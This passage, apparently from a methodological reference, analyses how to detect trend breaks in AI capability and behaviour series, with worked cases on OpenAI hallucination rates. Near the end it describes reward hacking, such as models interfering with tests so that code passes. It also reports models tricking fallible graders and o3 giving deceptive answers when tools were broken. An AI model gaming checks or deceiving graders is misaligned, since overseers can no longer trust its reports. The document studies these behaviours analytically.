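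In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how to correct for searching for the break date. The analyst calculates *F* at every date except those too close to either end, then compares the largest value with critical values for a maximum. In large samples, searching the middle 70% of a series roughly doubles the critical value for two coefficients. However, Andrews's tables don't cover series with a time trend, so they are poorly suited to a trend across eight or ten models.

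A cruder correction, which works for a series of any length, divides the 5% risk of a false positive equally among the possible splits. A series of ten models with at least three on each side has five possible splits, so each is tested at 1%, which raises the critical *F* from 5.14 to 10.9. This is somewhat too strict, because neighboring splits share most of their data. A forecaster who fixes the date beforehand from public facts, such as the release of a developer's first reasoning model, needs no correction and can use the 5.14 threshold.

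In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several unknown breaks. Their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error for one break, then for two, and so on, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. Two breaks require three lines, which have six coefficients. In a series of eight models, that leaves only two degrees of freedom, before counting the two break dates. Most behavior series have too little data to support more than one break.

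Simulation is the best way to find out how often a particular search method reports a break that isn't there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, tested its method this way. The researchers generated artificial benchmark scores, fitted two segments with the break date left free, and counted an acceleration if the later slope was large enough relative to the earlier one. The method usually found a simulated doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average when there was none, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation. Anyone with a behavior series can run the same check by simulating a few thousand series with one slope and realistic scatter, and counting how often their procedure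 reports a break.

### BIC and forecasting tests

Many published break analyses use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rather than an *F* test:

BIC = *n* ln(RSS / *n*) + *p* ln(*n*)

Here *p* is the number of fitted coefficients, and the second term penalizes complexity. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. Unlike the Chow test, BIC can compare curves that aren't special cases of each other, such as two lines and an exponential.

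BIC is less reliable with few models because it rests on a large-sample approximation. With eight models, BIC selects two lines over one if they remove just 41% of the squared error, whereas the Chow test requires 78%. If the scatter is random and there is no break, BIC will still select two lines 55% of the time with six models, 35% with eight, 25% with ten and 9% with twenty. These figures assume that the break date is fixed in advance. Searching for the date makes false breaks more common unless the analyst adds a penalty for it.

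Epoch AI used BIC to compare one line with two connected segments on 17 record-setting ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The line had a BIC of 50.4 and the segments had 47.0, even with the break date counted as a coefficient. Epoch converts the difference to a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of the segments. It also redrew the 17 points at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and BIC favored the segments in about 80% of the draws and the line in the rest. These results are decent evidence of a change.

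Expanding-window cross-validation compares candidate curves by how well they forecast rather than how well they fit. The analyst fits each curve to the earliest part of the series, predicts the later points, and records the errors, then adds one more observation to the fitting data and repeats. A curve that fits noise will usually predict badly, so the method needs no separate penalty for complexity.

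The method suits forecasters well, but it can't correct for hindsight. In the summer of 2024, nobody could fit a separate line to reasoning models, because none were public. Someone who adds "two lines, split by reasoning" to the list of candidates in 2026 already knows what happened. A good score for that curve shows that the split describes the data well, but it isn't evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the break.

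### Record scores and related models

The critical values above hold only if the scatter around the trend lines is independent, roughly normal, and equally wide on both sides of the break. Data on AI models violate all of these conditions to some extent, and series of record scores violate them badly.

Record-only series can hide a deterioration, as the previous section showed, and their errors aren't independent. If one model gets a lucky score, later models must beat that score to enter the series, so an error in one point affects which later points are included.

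Successive models also share training data, code and sometimes the same pretrained model. If o3 is unusually good at something, o3-pro probably is too, so counting them as two independent points overstates the evidence. If neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance of an average over a long series is three times what the formula for independent errors gives. A break test that assumes independent errors will therefore reject the single line too often. Counting each family of closely related models once is an easy but rough remedy, and simulating series with correlated errors is better.

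In a pooled index such as the ECI, scores can also share errors even when the models have nothing in common. The index is estimated from all models and all tests together, so one new benchmark can move many scores at once.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, mentioned in the previous section, is the fullest comparison of one trend with several alternatives. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; and two indexes that Epoch built, one from several sets of math problems and one from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a coding test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

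Epoch fitted eight curves to each series, where *y* is the score and *t* is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or one with a bend | BIC decides whether there is a bend |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slight, smooth acceleration |
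| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | Growth without limit as a fixed date approaches |

The smooth curves matter because a gradual acceleration can look like a break. If a quadratic had predicted as well as two lines in every case, there would be little reason to link the change to reasoning models in particular.

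For the cross-validation, the first fitting window ended in January 2024 for METR's series, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch calculated the root mean square error for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen 6 months in advance as the main criterion, to balance a realistic forecasting distance against the short span of the data. To check whether the best curve depended on a few points, it then dropped single observations (or blocks of 10% in the daily versions of the data) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch calls this technique approximate and doesn't claim it is a formal test.

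On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smooth accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the growth rate precisely. The evidence that progress didn't follow one constant rate is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

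WeirdML showed no break, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It also notes WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test may have lacked the power to detect a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reasoning RL is easiest to apply. This fits the idea that the training caused the acceleration, but it also means the result may not extend to other skills.

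Epoch's split is imperfect, as the previous section explained, so the two-line fit can't separate the effect of reasoning RL from the effects of other changes made in the same months.

None of the eight curves levels off, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a model that does, with one S-shaped curve for base models and another for reasoning. The base curve is steepest just after the release of o1-preview. The reasoning curve was projected to reach its steepest point in the near future and then plateau unless another breakthrough arrived. The paper's measure of fit is its error on the same data used for fitting, a much easier test than Epoch's. Still, two S-curves and two straight lines can look nearly identical over a couple of years but give very different forecasts.

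### Recomputing the break in the ECI

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis includes a table of scores, so anyone can recompute the test. The table lists 10 models that set records among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and 13 that set records among reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The calculations below are this reference's own, based on the central scores, and are not Epoch's results.

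One line through all 23 models leaves an RSS of 292.1. Two separate lines leave 33.1 for the non-reasoning models and 14.7 for the reasoning models, or 47.8 in total. Therefore

*F* = [(292.1 − 47.8) / 2] / [47.8 / 19] ≈ 48.5

The 5% critical value is 3.52. Even allowing for record scores and related models, an *F* this large is hard to dismiss as noise.

The next question is which coefficient produces this result. GPT-4 affects the answer unusually strongly because it came out almost a year before the next model on its trend line, so the second column shows the results without GPT-4.

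| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning slope (points a year) | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning slope (points a year) | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Ratio of slopes | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Gap between the lines, September 12, 2024 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Gap between the lines, mid-December 2024 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| RSS, one line | 292.1 | 101.7 |
| RSS, two parallel lines | 144.5 | 25.7 |
| RSS, two free lines | 47.8 | 16.2 |
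| Chow *F* | 48.5 | 47.6 |

Removing the March 2023 version of GPT-4, one of 23 models, hardly changes *F* but cuts the ratio of slopes from 2.2 to 1.3. The claim that progress has more than doubled in speed therefore rests largely on one score, which is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for it runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, compared with 126.2 for the March version. Using the June score instead would make the non-reasoning slope about 8.3.

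The jump is much more stable. In mid-December 2024, around the time o1 entered the table, the reasoning line was about 6 points above the non-reasoning line, whether or not GPT-4 is included. Both groups have models on either side of that date, so the estimate doesn't require extrapolating either line. Dropping o1-mini, the small model that starts the reasoning line, also makes little difference.

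The parallel-line row separates the effect of the jump from that of the change in slope. Parallel lines can differ in level but not in slope, and they account for about 60% of the improvement in fit with GPT-4 included and about 90% without it. Letting the slopes differ improves the fit further, by enough to pass the usual 5% threshold in both cases. But the slopes differ only modestly, at 14.2 points a year against 10.8, and the usual threshold is too easy to pass with data like these. Forecasters can rely on the jump, but the size of the speedup is unsettled.

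### The timing objection

Two of the analyses above put the break before the first reasoning models, too early for those models to have caused it. Epoch AI fitted two connected segments to its 17 records, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best fit put the break on April 8, 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date was wide, from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, but it ended before the release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also puts the break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI uses the paper's method and much of the same data.

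One reply is that Epoch required the two segments to meet at the bend, so its fit can't contain a jump. If the real series jumps in September, the best connected fit has to bend upward earlier to reach the higher level. The two ECI lines from the worked example (with GPT-4) show this effect. They cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, seven months before o1-preview, even though the model labels put the jump in September.

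A more direct check, also calculated for this reference, merges the two groups in the same table and keeps only the models that set an overall record. That leaves 18 models, five non-reasoning ones followed by 13 reasoning ones. If the two trend lines don't have to meet, the best split falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-mini in September, with an RSS of 19.3. If they do have to meet, the best bend falls at the end of February 2024 or earlier, with an RSS of 30.9. The early date therefore comes at least partly from requiring the lines to meet. However, only five models precede the split, so revising one or two scores could change this result.

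Epoch AI also found a speedup in METR's time horizons and dated it to October 2024, just after o1-preview was released. The estimated date varies between series, which is expected because each has so few points near the break.

The objection is still partly valid, because the scores of non-reasoning models also began to rise faster. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4 had nearly a year before. Over the next 12 months, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. These models didn't reason at length before answering, so that can't explain the rise. Heavier reinforcement learning without visible reasoning might explain it, and so might better training data. Most plausibly, progress sped up for both kinds of model in early 2024, and there was a separate jump when reasoning models arrived. An analysis limited to one break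 has to treat these two changes as one.

### A possible fault in the measure

A more radical objection is that the measurement scales stretched and the models didn't accelerate at all. The blog post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* develops this suggestion for the ECI and METR's time horizons.

The method behind Epoch's mathematics index gives the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is the question's discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. The ECI treats whole benchmarks in a similar way. If newer benchmarks discriminate more sharply and the method doesn't fully correct for this, the same real improvement will produce a larger rise in the index.

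The post reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. METR's suite is similarly divided, with its very short tasks from one collection and most of its longer tasks from another. The post suggests that the second collection discriminates more sharply, and that the acceleration in METR's data starts about where models move from the first collection to the second. If so, the ECI and METR's series have the same flaw and don't corroborate each other. WeirdML, a single test with relatively low discrimination, shows no acceleration, as this account predicts.

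The post's author calls the analysis ad hoc and far from conclusive. Benchmarks would also look sharper if the index were working properly and had already corrected for them. Very easy and very hard benchmarks may appear less discriminating just because most recent models score near the top or bottom. WeirdML doesn't settle the matter either, since Epoch's explanations (untargeted conditions and too little early data) account for it equally well.

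Stretching also can't explain the whole jump. It changes the size of the gaps between models but not their order, and o1 outscored GPT-4.5, which came out two months later. That result could still be an artifact if the choice of benchmarks favors reasoning models, which is harder to rule out because so many of the newer benchmarks test reasoning. Refitting the ECI using only benchmarks that existed before o1-preview would help check this. The author didn't attempt it, and expects the smaller dataset would be too noisy to show a change in trend even if it were real. For now, the possibility is a good reason to distrust precise slope ratios, but a weaker reason to doubt that reasoning models were better at the tasks in these tests.

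### From capability to behavior

All of this evidence comes from tests of skill, so it doesn't show that hallucination, reward hacking or any other behavior broke trend in September 2024. Even for capability, the break appeared in only three of Epoch's four measures. These results are a weaker guide to behavior, which also depends on training that has little to do with skill, such as training on when to refuse or admit ignorance. A developer can change that training at any release, making a behavior more or less common.

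A capability break doesn't show the direction of a behavioral one either. A more capable model knows more facts, so it might make fewer false statements. It might also attempt more questions and so make more false statements. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the series flat despite a large change in the model.

Reasoning RL may also have affected a behavior that shows no visible change. Suppose the rate of an unwanted behavior falls by half a percentage point for every point gained on the ECI. The jump of about 6 ECI points would then lower the rate by 3 percentage points. With eight models and the same 2-point scatter as before, the Chow test would detect a shift of that size only 9% of the time.

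## Worked case: hallucination rates before and after reasoning models

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its newest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, gave more false answers than o1 on both of its factual tests. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, an essay written a few weeks later, lists coverage in The New York Times, TechCrunch and Forbes, and notes that some people took the rise as a sign that AI progress had stalled. Many readers concluded that reasoning itself makes models hallucinate.

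In OpenAI's own results, the hallucination rate fell when the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and rose two releases later. If the switch to reasoning models had caused the rise, the rate should have jumped with the first ones.

### The PersonQA series

OpenAI has published results for five larger models and three small ones on PersonQA, its test of publicly available facts about people. The table uses the first value it published for each model. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that the first two are shares of all questions.

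| Model | Reasoning model | Correct | Hallucinated | Attempt rate | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.50 | 0.30 | 80% | 37.5% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 0.55 | 0.23 | 78% | 29% |
| o1 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.20 | 75% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.78 | 0.19 | 97% | 20% |
| o3 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.33 | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini (small) | No | 0.28 | 0.52 | 80% | 65% |
| o1-mini (small) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.27 | 47% | 57% |
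| o4-mini (small) | Yes | 0.36 | 0.48 | 84% | 57% |

In both sizes, the first reasoning models hallucinated less than their predecessors, as OpenAI noted when it released o1. The rate then rose by 13 percentage points from o1 to o3, but o3 was still only 3 points above GPT-4o.

The 13-point rise is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI's system cards don't give the number of PersonQA questions, but a gap that size would be statistically significant with about 90 questions. The 3-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would need roughly 1,800 to be significant. Someone who had tested only those two models might reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed.

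Hallucination rates on SimpleQA also fell from GPT-4o to o1-preview and rose at o3. But the fall is probably exaggerated. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that most questions had to make either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included, which raises GPT-4o's measured rate.

### More answers, or worse answers

A model's hallucination rate is the product of two other rates:

hallucination rate = attempt rate × error rate among attempts

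The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong. This gives 0.75 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20 for o1 and 0.92 × 0.36 ≈ 0.33 for o3. A model can therefore hallucinate more because it answers more questions, because a larger share of its answers is wrong, or both.

From GPT-4o to o1, the hallucination rate fell by 10 points, about 8 from a lower error rate among attempted answers and 2 from fewer attempts. (This split averages the results of changing the error rate first and changing the number of attempts first.) From o1 to o3, the rate rose by 13 points, about 5 from more attempts and 8 from a higher error rate among them.

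The two factors are not independent, so this does not necessarily mean that o3's answers had mostly become less reliable. A model that abstains well will skip the questions it is least likely to get right. If its successor tries those questions too, the error rate among attempts will rise even if the successor knows just as much. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 17 more answers than o1, a net increase of 4 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Guessing on questions that o1 would have declined could have produced that pattern. OpenAI hasn't published the question-by-question results that would settle whether this happened.

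OpenAI gave a similar explanation in April 2025. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall," which led to more accurate claims as well as more false ones. It found the effect minor on SimpleQA but more pronounced on PersonQA, and said it needed more research to understand the cause. The lower values for o1 in that card fit this explanation somewhat better, since 12 of the 29 additional answers were correct.

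The small models are a cleaner example. From o1-mini to o4-mini, the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 to 0.48 while the error rate among attempts stayed at 57%, so the whole rise came from o4-mini attempting more questions. o1-mini's low rate was also unimpressive, since the model declined more than half the questions and got fewer right than GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4.5 answered almost every question and still had the lowest hallucination rate in the table. Answering often leads to many false statements only when the model lacks the information to answer correctly, and GPT-4.5 answered far more questions correctly than the other models. A series that records only the hallucination rate would show GPT-4.5 (0.19) and o1 (0.20) as nearly equal, although GPT-4.5 attempted 97% of the questions and o1 attempted 75%.

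### How far the denominator can be trusted

All of this depends on which denominator OpenAI used. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but as with SimpleQA, that description doesn't match the published numbers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) breaks down o4-mini's SimpleQA results as 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% abstentions, so the published SimpleQA rates are shares of all questions. There is no such breakdown for PersonQA, but it is reasonable to assume that OpenAI treated the two tests alike, because it reports them in the same table under the same two headings.

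If PersonQA accuracy is instead a share of all questions and the hallucination rate is a share of attempts, the attempt rate is accuracy divided by (1 − hallucination rate), which gives 71% for GPT-4o, 69% for o1 and 88% for o3. o3 still answers many more questions than o1, but whether its answers are more reliable than GPT-4o's depends on the reading. o3's answers are wrong slightly less often than GPT-4o's under the first reading (36% against 37.5%) and slightly more often under the second (33% against 30%).

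Alternatively, OpenAI may have counted individual claims, as its remark about o3 might suggest. One answer could then contain both a correct and a false claim, so the two rates could not be split this way.

### Why training might reward a guess

*Why language models hallucinate* summarizes a paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses a date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it replies "I don't know," it gets no credit. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses scores higher when only correct answers count.

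The argument is easy to put in symbols. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. A model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With no penalty (*k* = 0), a model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With *k* = 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with *k* = 3 only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to score answers this way, penalizing confident errors more than uncertainty.

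Which of OpenAI's models scores higher on PersonQA depends on *k*, the number of points deducted for a wrong answer. If only correct answers count, o3 beats o1 by 0.59 to 0.55. If *k* is more than about 0.3, o1 scores higher. With o1's later, lower values, that threshold rises to about 0.7.

Reinforcement learning can apply the same incentive directly. Suppose one of DeepSeek's 16 attempts at a question guesses right and the rest guess wrong or abstain. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +3.9 and all the others get −0.26, so an honest "I don't know" is penalized as much as a wrong guess. Training therefore pushes the model toward answering.

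OpenAI describes a related effect in the GPT-5 card. It writes that its models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

However, the incentive account has two weaknesses as an explanation of a break. First, it applies to models on both sides of September 2024. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, yet it attempted 99% of SimpleQA questions when OpenAI first tested it, so it hardly needed reasoning RL to learn to guess. Second, the first reasoning models moved in the wrong direction, with o1-preview attempting 86% of the questions and o1-mini only 67%. OpenAI suggested at the time that these models could use their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer. It also found that o1-preview was the best calibrated of the four models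 it compared. When asked the same question 100 times, o1-preview gave its most common answer about as often as such answers were correct.

So reasoning may help a model notice its ignorance while rewards for correct answers teach it to guess anyway, and the balance could differ from one release to the next. That would explain a fall at o1 and a rise at o3. It would also explain almost any other sequence, which is a good reason not to lean on it for a forecast. (Controlled studies, which a later section covers, can separate the two effects.)

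The balance also differed between tests of the same model. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions to which the right answer is "unknown." GPT-4o got 97% of these right, o1-preview 63% and o1 96%. Judged by BBQ alone, the introduction of reasoning would look like a pulse, because guessing rose sharply with the first reasoning model and fell back by the next release. SimpleQA showed an improvement when that first model was introduced.

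### The fall after o3

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it stopped reporting PersonQA results. On every factual test in the GPT-5 system card, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking hallucinated less than o3, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the metric, as an earlier section showed.

The biggest gains came on long answers. OpenAI used prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact for detailed responses about specific objects or broad concepts and FActScore for biographies of notable people. As the grader, o3 listed the factual claims in each response, then searched the web to mark them true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. In OpenAI's chart for FActScore without browsing, 24.2% of o3's claims were false, compared with 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's.

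If the bars in the same chart follow the order of its legend, GPT-4o's error rates without browsing were 0.9% and 1.1% on the two halves of LongFact and 5.6% on FActScore. The corresponding rates were 5.9%, 7.9% and 24.2% for o3, and 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking. On long answers, o3 would therefore have been about four to seven times as error-prone as GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking would have reversed most of the increase. OpenAI's text confirms the comparison between gpt-5-thinking and o3 but doesn't mention GPT-4o's results, so these figures deserve some caution. A model can also achieve a low claim-level error rate by sticking to safe, familiar claims.

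OpenAI says that reducing hallucinations was one of its aims in training GPT-5. It trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on their own knowledge, focusing on complex, open-ended factual prompts. The gains fit that focus, as they were largest on open-ended prompts and smallest on SimpleQA's short questions.

OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove. In others, the search tool was broken or the image the user asked about was missing. On similar tests afterwards, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 11% of the time when browsing tools were broken, compared with 61% for o3, and 9% of the time when images were missing, compared with 87% for o3.

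Those tests closely resemble the training, so they tend to overstate what the model learned. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built from unanswerable and badly posed questions. The score for recognizing when to abstain rose from 0.44 for o3 to 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking gave 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3, 1 more right answer and 5 more abstentions. The change was much larger between the small models. Abstentions rose from 1% of questions with o4-mini to 52% with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, while the error rate fell from 75% to 26% and accuracy fell by only 2 points.

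All these models are reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. A few months after o3, OpenAI used the same kind of training to reward models for not guessing, so o3's frequent guessing wasn't a fixed property of that training.

### The series in 2026

The published numbers no longer form a single series after GPT-5. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports results for three models on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the share of responses with a major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. The 40% drop in the headline is relative to GPT-5.1, which had the highest rates of the three. Compared with GPT-5, GPT-5.2's rate of incorrect claims was 27% lower and its rate of responses with a major error was 21% lower.

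In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) listed no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations. By July, OpenAI had a new test, which ran new models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It recorded whether the new models made any factual error and whether they repeated the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings.

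These conversations can show whether OpenAI has fixed known mistakes, but they are a poor basis for a trend. Like the prompts written against o3-mini, they come from earlier models' failures, so even an equally unreliable new model would avoid some of those errors by luck. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports another rise, after OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering responses. The October 29 version had higher factual error rates than the October 7 version on all six metrics that OpenAI measured, though lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5's default model had also raised its hallucination rate slightly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 came to ChatGPT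 with far fewer hallucinations, according to Geekweek Interia's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

| Date | Model | Test | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Dec 2024 | o1-preview, o1 | PersonQA, SimpleQA | Below GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | o3 | PersonQA, SimpleQA | Above o1 |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | SimpleQA, ChatGPT-style prompts, LongFact, FActScore | Below o3 |
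| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | ChatGPT-style prompts | Below GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations flagged by users | Slightly below GPT-5.5 |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Conversations flagged by users | Well below GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Oct 29, 2026 | GPT-6 Luna (updated) | Six factual error metrics | Above the October 7 version |

Most rows compare a new model with its predecessor, so the table shows the direction of each step but doesn't put all the models on a common scale. No comparison links GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Running o3 and GPT-4o on the newer tests would fix much of this, but developers have little reason to pay to test models they have replaced.

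Hallucination rates also rose with GPT-5.1 and the Luna update. Neither introduced a new kind of training, so rates can evidently rise between ordinary releases, which matters for interpreting the rise at o3. That rise was much larger in percentage points than the one at GPT-5.1, but the tests are too different for a fair comparison.

### Other developers

A break caused by reasoning RL should also appear in other companies' reasoning models. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* discusses the LLM Confabulation Leaderboard, an independent test of models from several developers. Models are given a text and asked questions that it doesn't answer, and any answer counts as a hallucination. Almost all of OpenAI's models hallucinated more than Google's newest Gemini models and Anthropic's newest Claude models.

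By then, Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models, so the essay attributes the problem to OpenAI's training rather than to reasoning in general. It also cites GPT-4.5, which answered more questions than earlier models while hallucinating less. This explanation is plausible, but the leaderboard compares companies at one moment in 2025. Google's and Anthropic's rates could have risen from a lower starting point, and only results for their older models could rule that out.

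The essay's other piece of evidence is weaker. The essay argues that GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was also refusing less and hallucinating more. But in OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, GPT-4o's hallucination rate fell between December 2024 and August 2025, and its abstentions rose from 1% to 4%.

### Trying the three forms

PersonQA shows the rise most clearly, so it is the best benchmark for trying a level shift, a slope change and a pulse. The time variable *t* counts releases, with GPT-4o at −1, o1-preview at 0, o1 at 1 and o3 at 2. GPT-4o is the only full-size model from before the break. The table gives the least-squares fit of each form, calculated for this reference, with errors in squared percentage points.

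| Form | Fitted pattern | Squared error left | Forecast for the release after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Rises 0.6 points per release | 107 | 28% |
| Level shift at o1-preview | Rises 5 points per release, with a one-off drop of 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Slope change at o1-preview | Falls 10 points per release before, rises 5 after | 43 | 35% |
| Pulse at o3 | Falls 5 points per release, with o3 19 points too high | 3 | 9% |
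| Level shift at o3 | Falls 5 points per release, with a lasting jump of 19 | 3 | 28% |

A level shift and a slope change at o1-preview fit the data equally well. The only earlier point is GPT-4o's 30%, and a line of any slope can pass through a single point, so the data can't show whether hallucination was rising before the break and then dropped, or was falling and then began to rise. Four models are also too few for a Chow test to help.

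The two forms that place the change at o3 fit much better, but they have three coefficients for four points, and the date of the change was chosen after seeing the data. The two can't be told apart because PersonQA has no results for a later model. One forecasts 9% and the other 28%.

The hallucination rate fell by 7 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, which is evidence against an upward jump when reasoning was introduced. Reasoning could have raised the rate only if the rate would otherwise have fallen further.

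GPT-4.5 helps to check that because it came out after o1 but is not a reasoning model, which gives the non-reasoning line a second point. By release date, the line falls from 30% in May 2024 (GPT-4o) to 19% in February 2025 (GPT-4.5). It is at about 25% when o1-preview came out and 22% at o1, and extending it to o3 gives 17%. The first two reasoning models were each about 2 points below the line, and o3 was 16 points above it. Two points are too few to estimate the line's margin of error, and OpenAI may have tested a later version of GPT-4o than the one it released in May. But the error would have to be large to hide an upward jump at o1-preview.

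Evidence from other tests is needed to tell whether the rise in hallucination rates at o3 was a pulse, meaning a temporary increase. The long-answer results look like a pulse, with low rates for GPT-4o, high rates for o3 and low rates again for gpt-5-thinking, all reported in one system card and scored by the same grader. But these results don't include o1, so they don't show when the rise began, and they depend on an uncertain reading of GPT-4o's bars in the chart. SimpleQA rates also rise and then fall, but by much less.

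A pulse would also mean something different here than in the first section's invented example, where it faded without explanation. OpenAI measured the problem, changed the training and rewarded the model for admitting failure. A forecaster who expects the next spike to disappear the same way is relying on the developer to notice it and decide to fix it.

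## Worked case: reward hacking, a series with almost no earlier half

PersonQA has results for only one full-size model from before September 2024, too few to show an earlier trend. There is even less early data for reward hacking. The best-known rates are for o3, released in April 2025, and METR, which measured them, had no comparable rates for earlier models. A chart of those rates would start after the suspected break, so it couldn't show whether the trend changed there.

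### How a checker can teach a model to cheat

A program that grades a model's work tests only what its author thought to check. *Hungry, Hungry Reward Hackers, and How We Catch Them* gives an example from GSO, a benchmark in which models make real software run faster. A change to the code succeeds if the software still works correctly and gains at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. But tests "verify outcomes, not intent," so a change that games the tests can pass all of them.

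Reasoning RL can reinforce this kind of cheating. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem that it can't yet solve, and one attempt passes by interfering with the tests. That attempt gets the same advantage of +3.9 as the lucky guess in the previous section. If the problem is easier and eight honest attempts also pass, each of the nine passing attempts gets +0.88. The cheating attempt's advantage is therefore more than four times as large on the problem that the model can't solve honestly.

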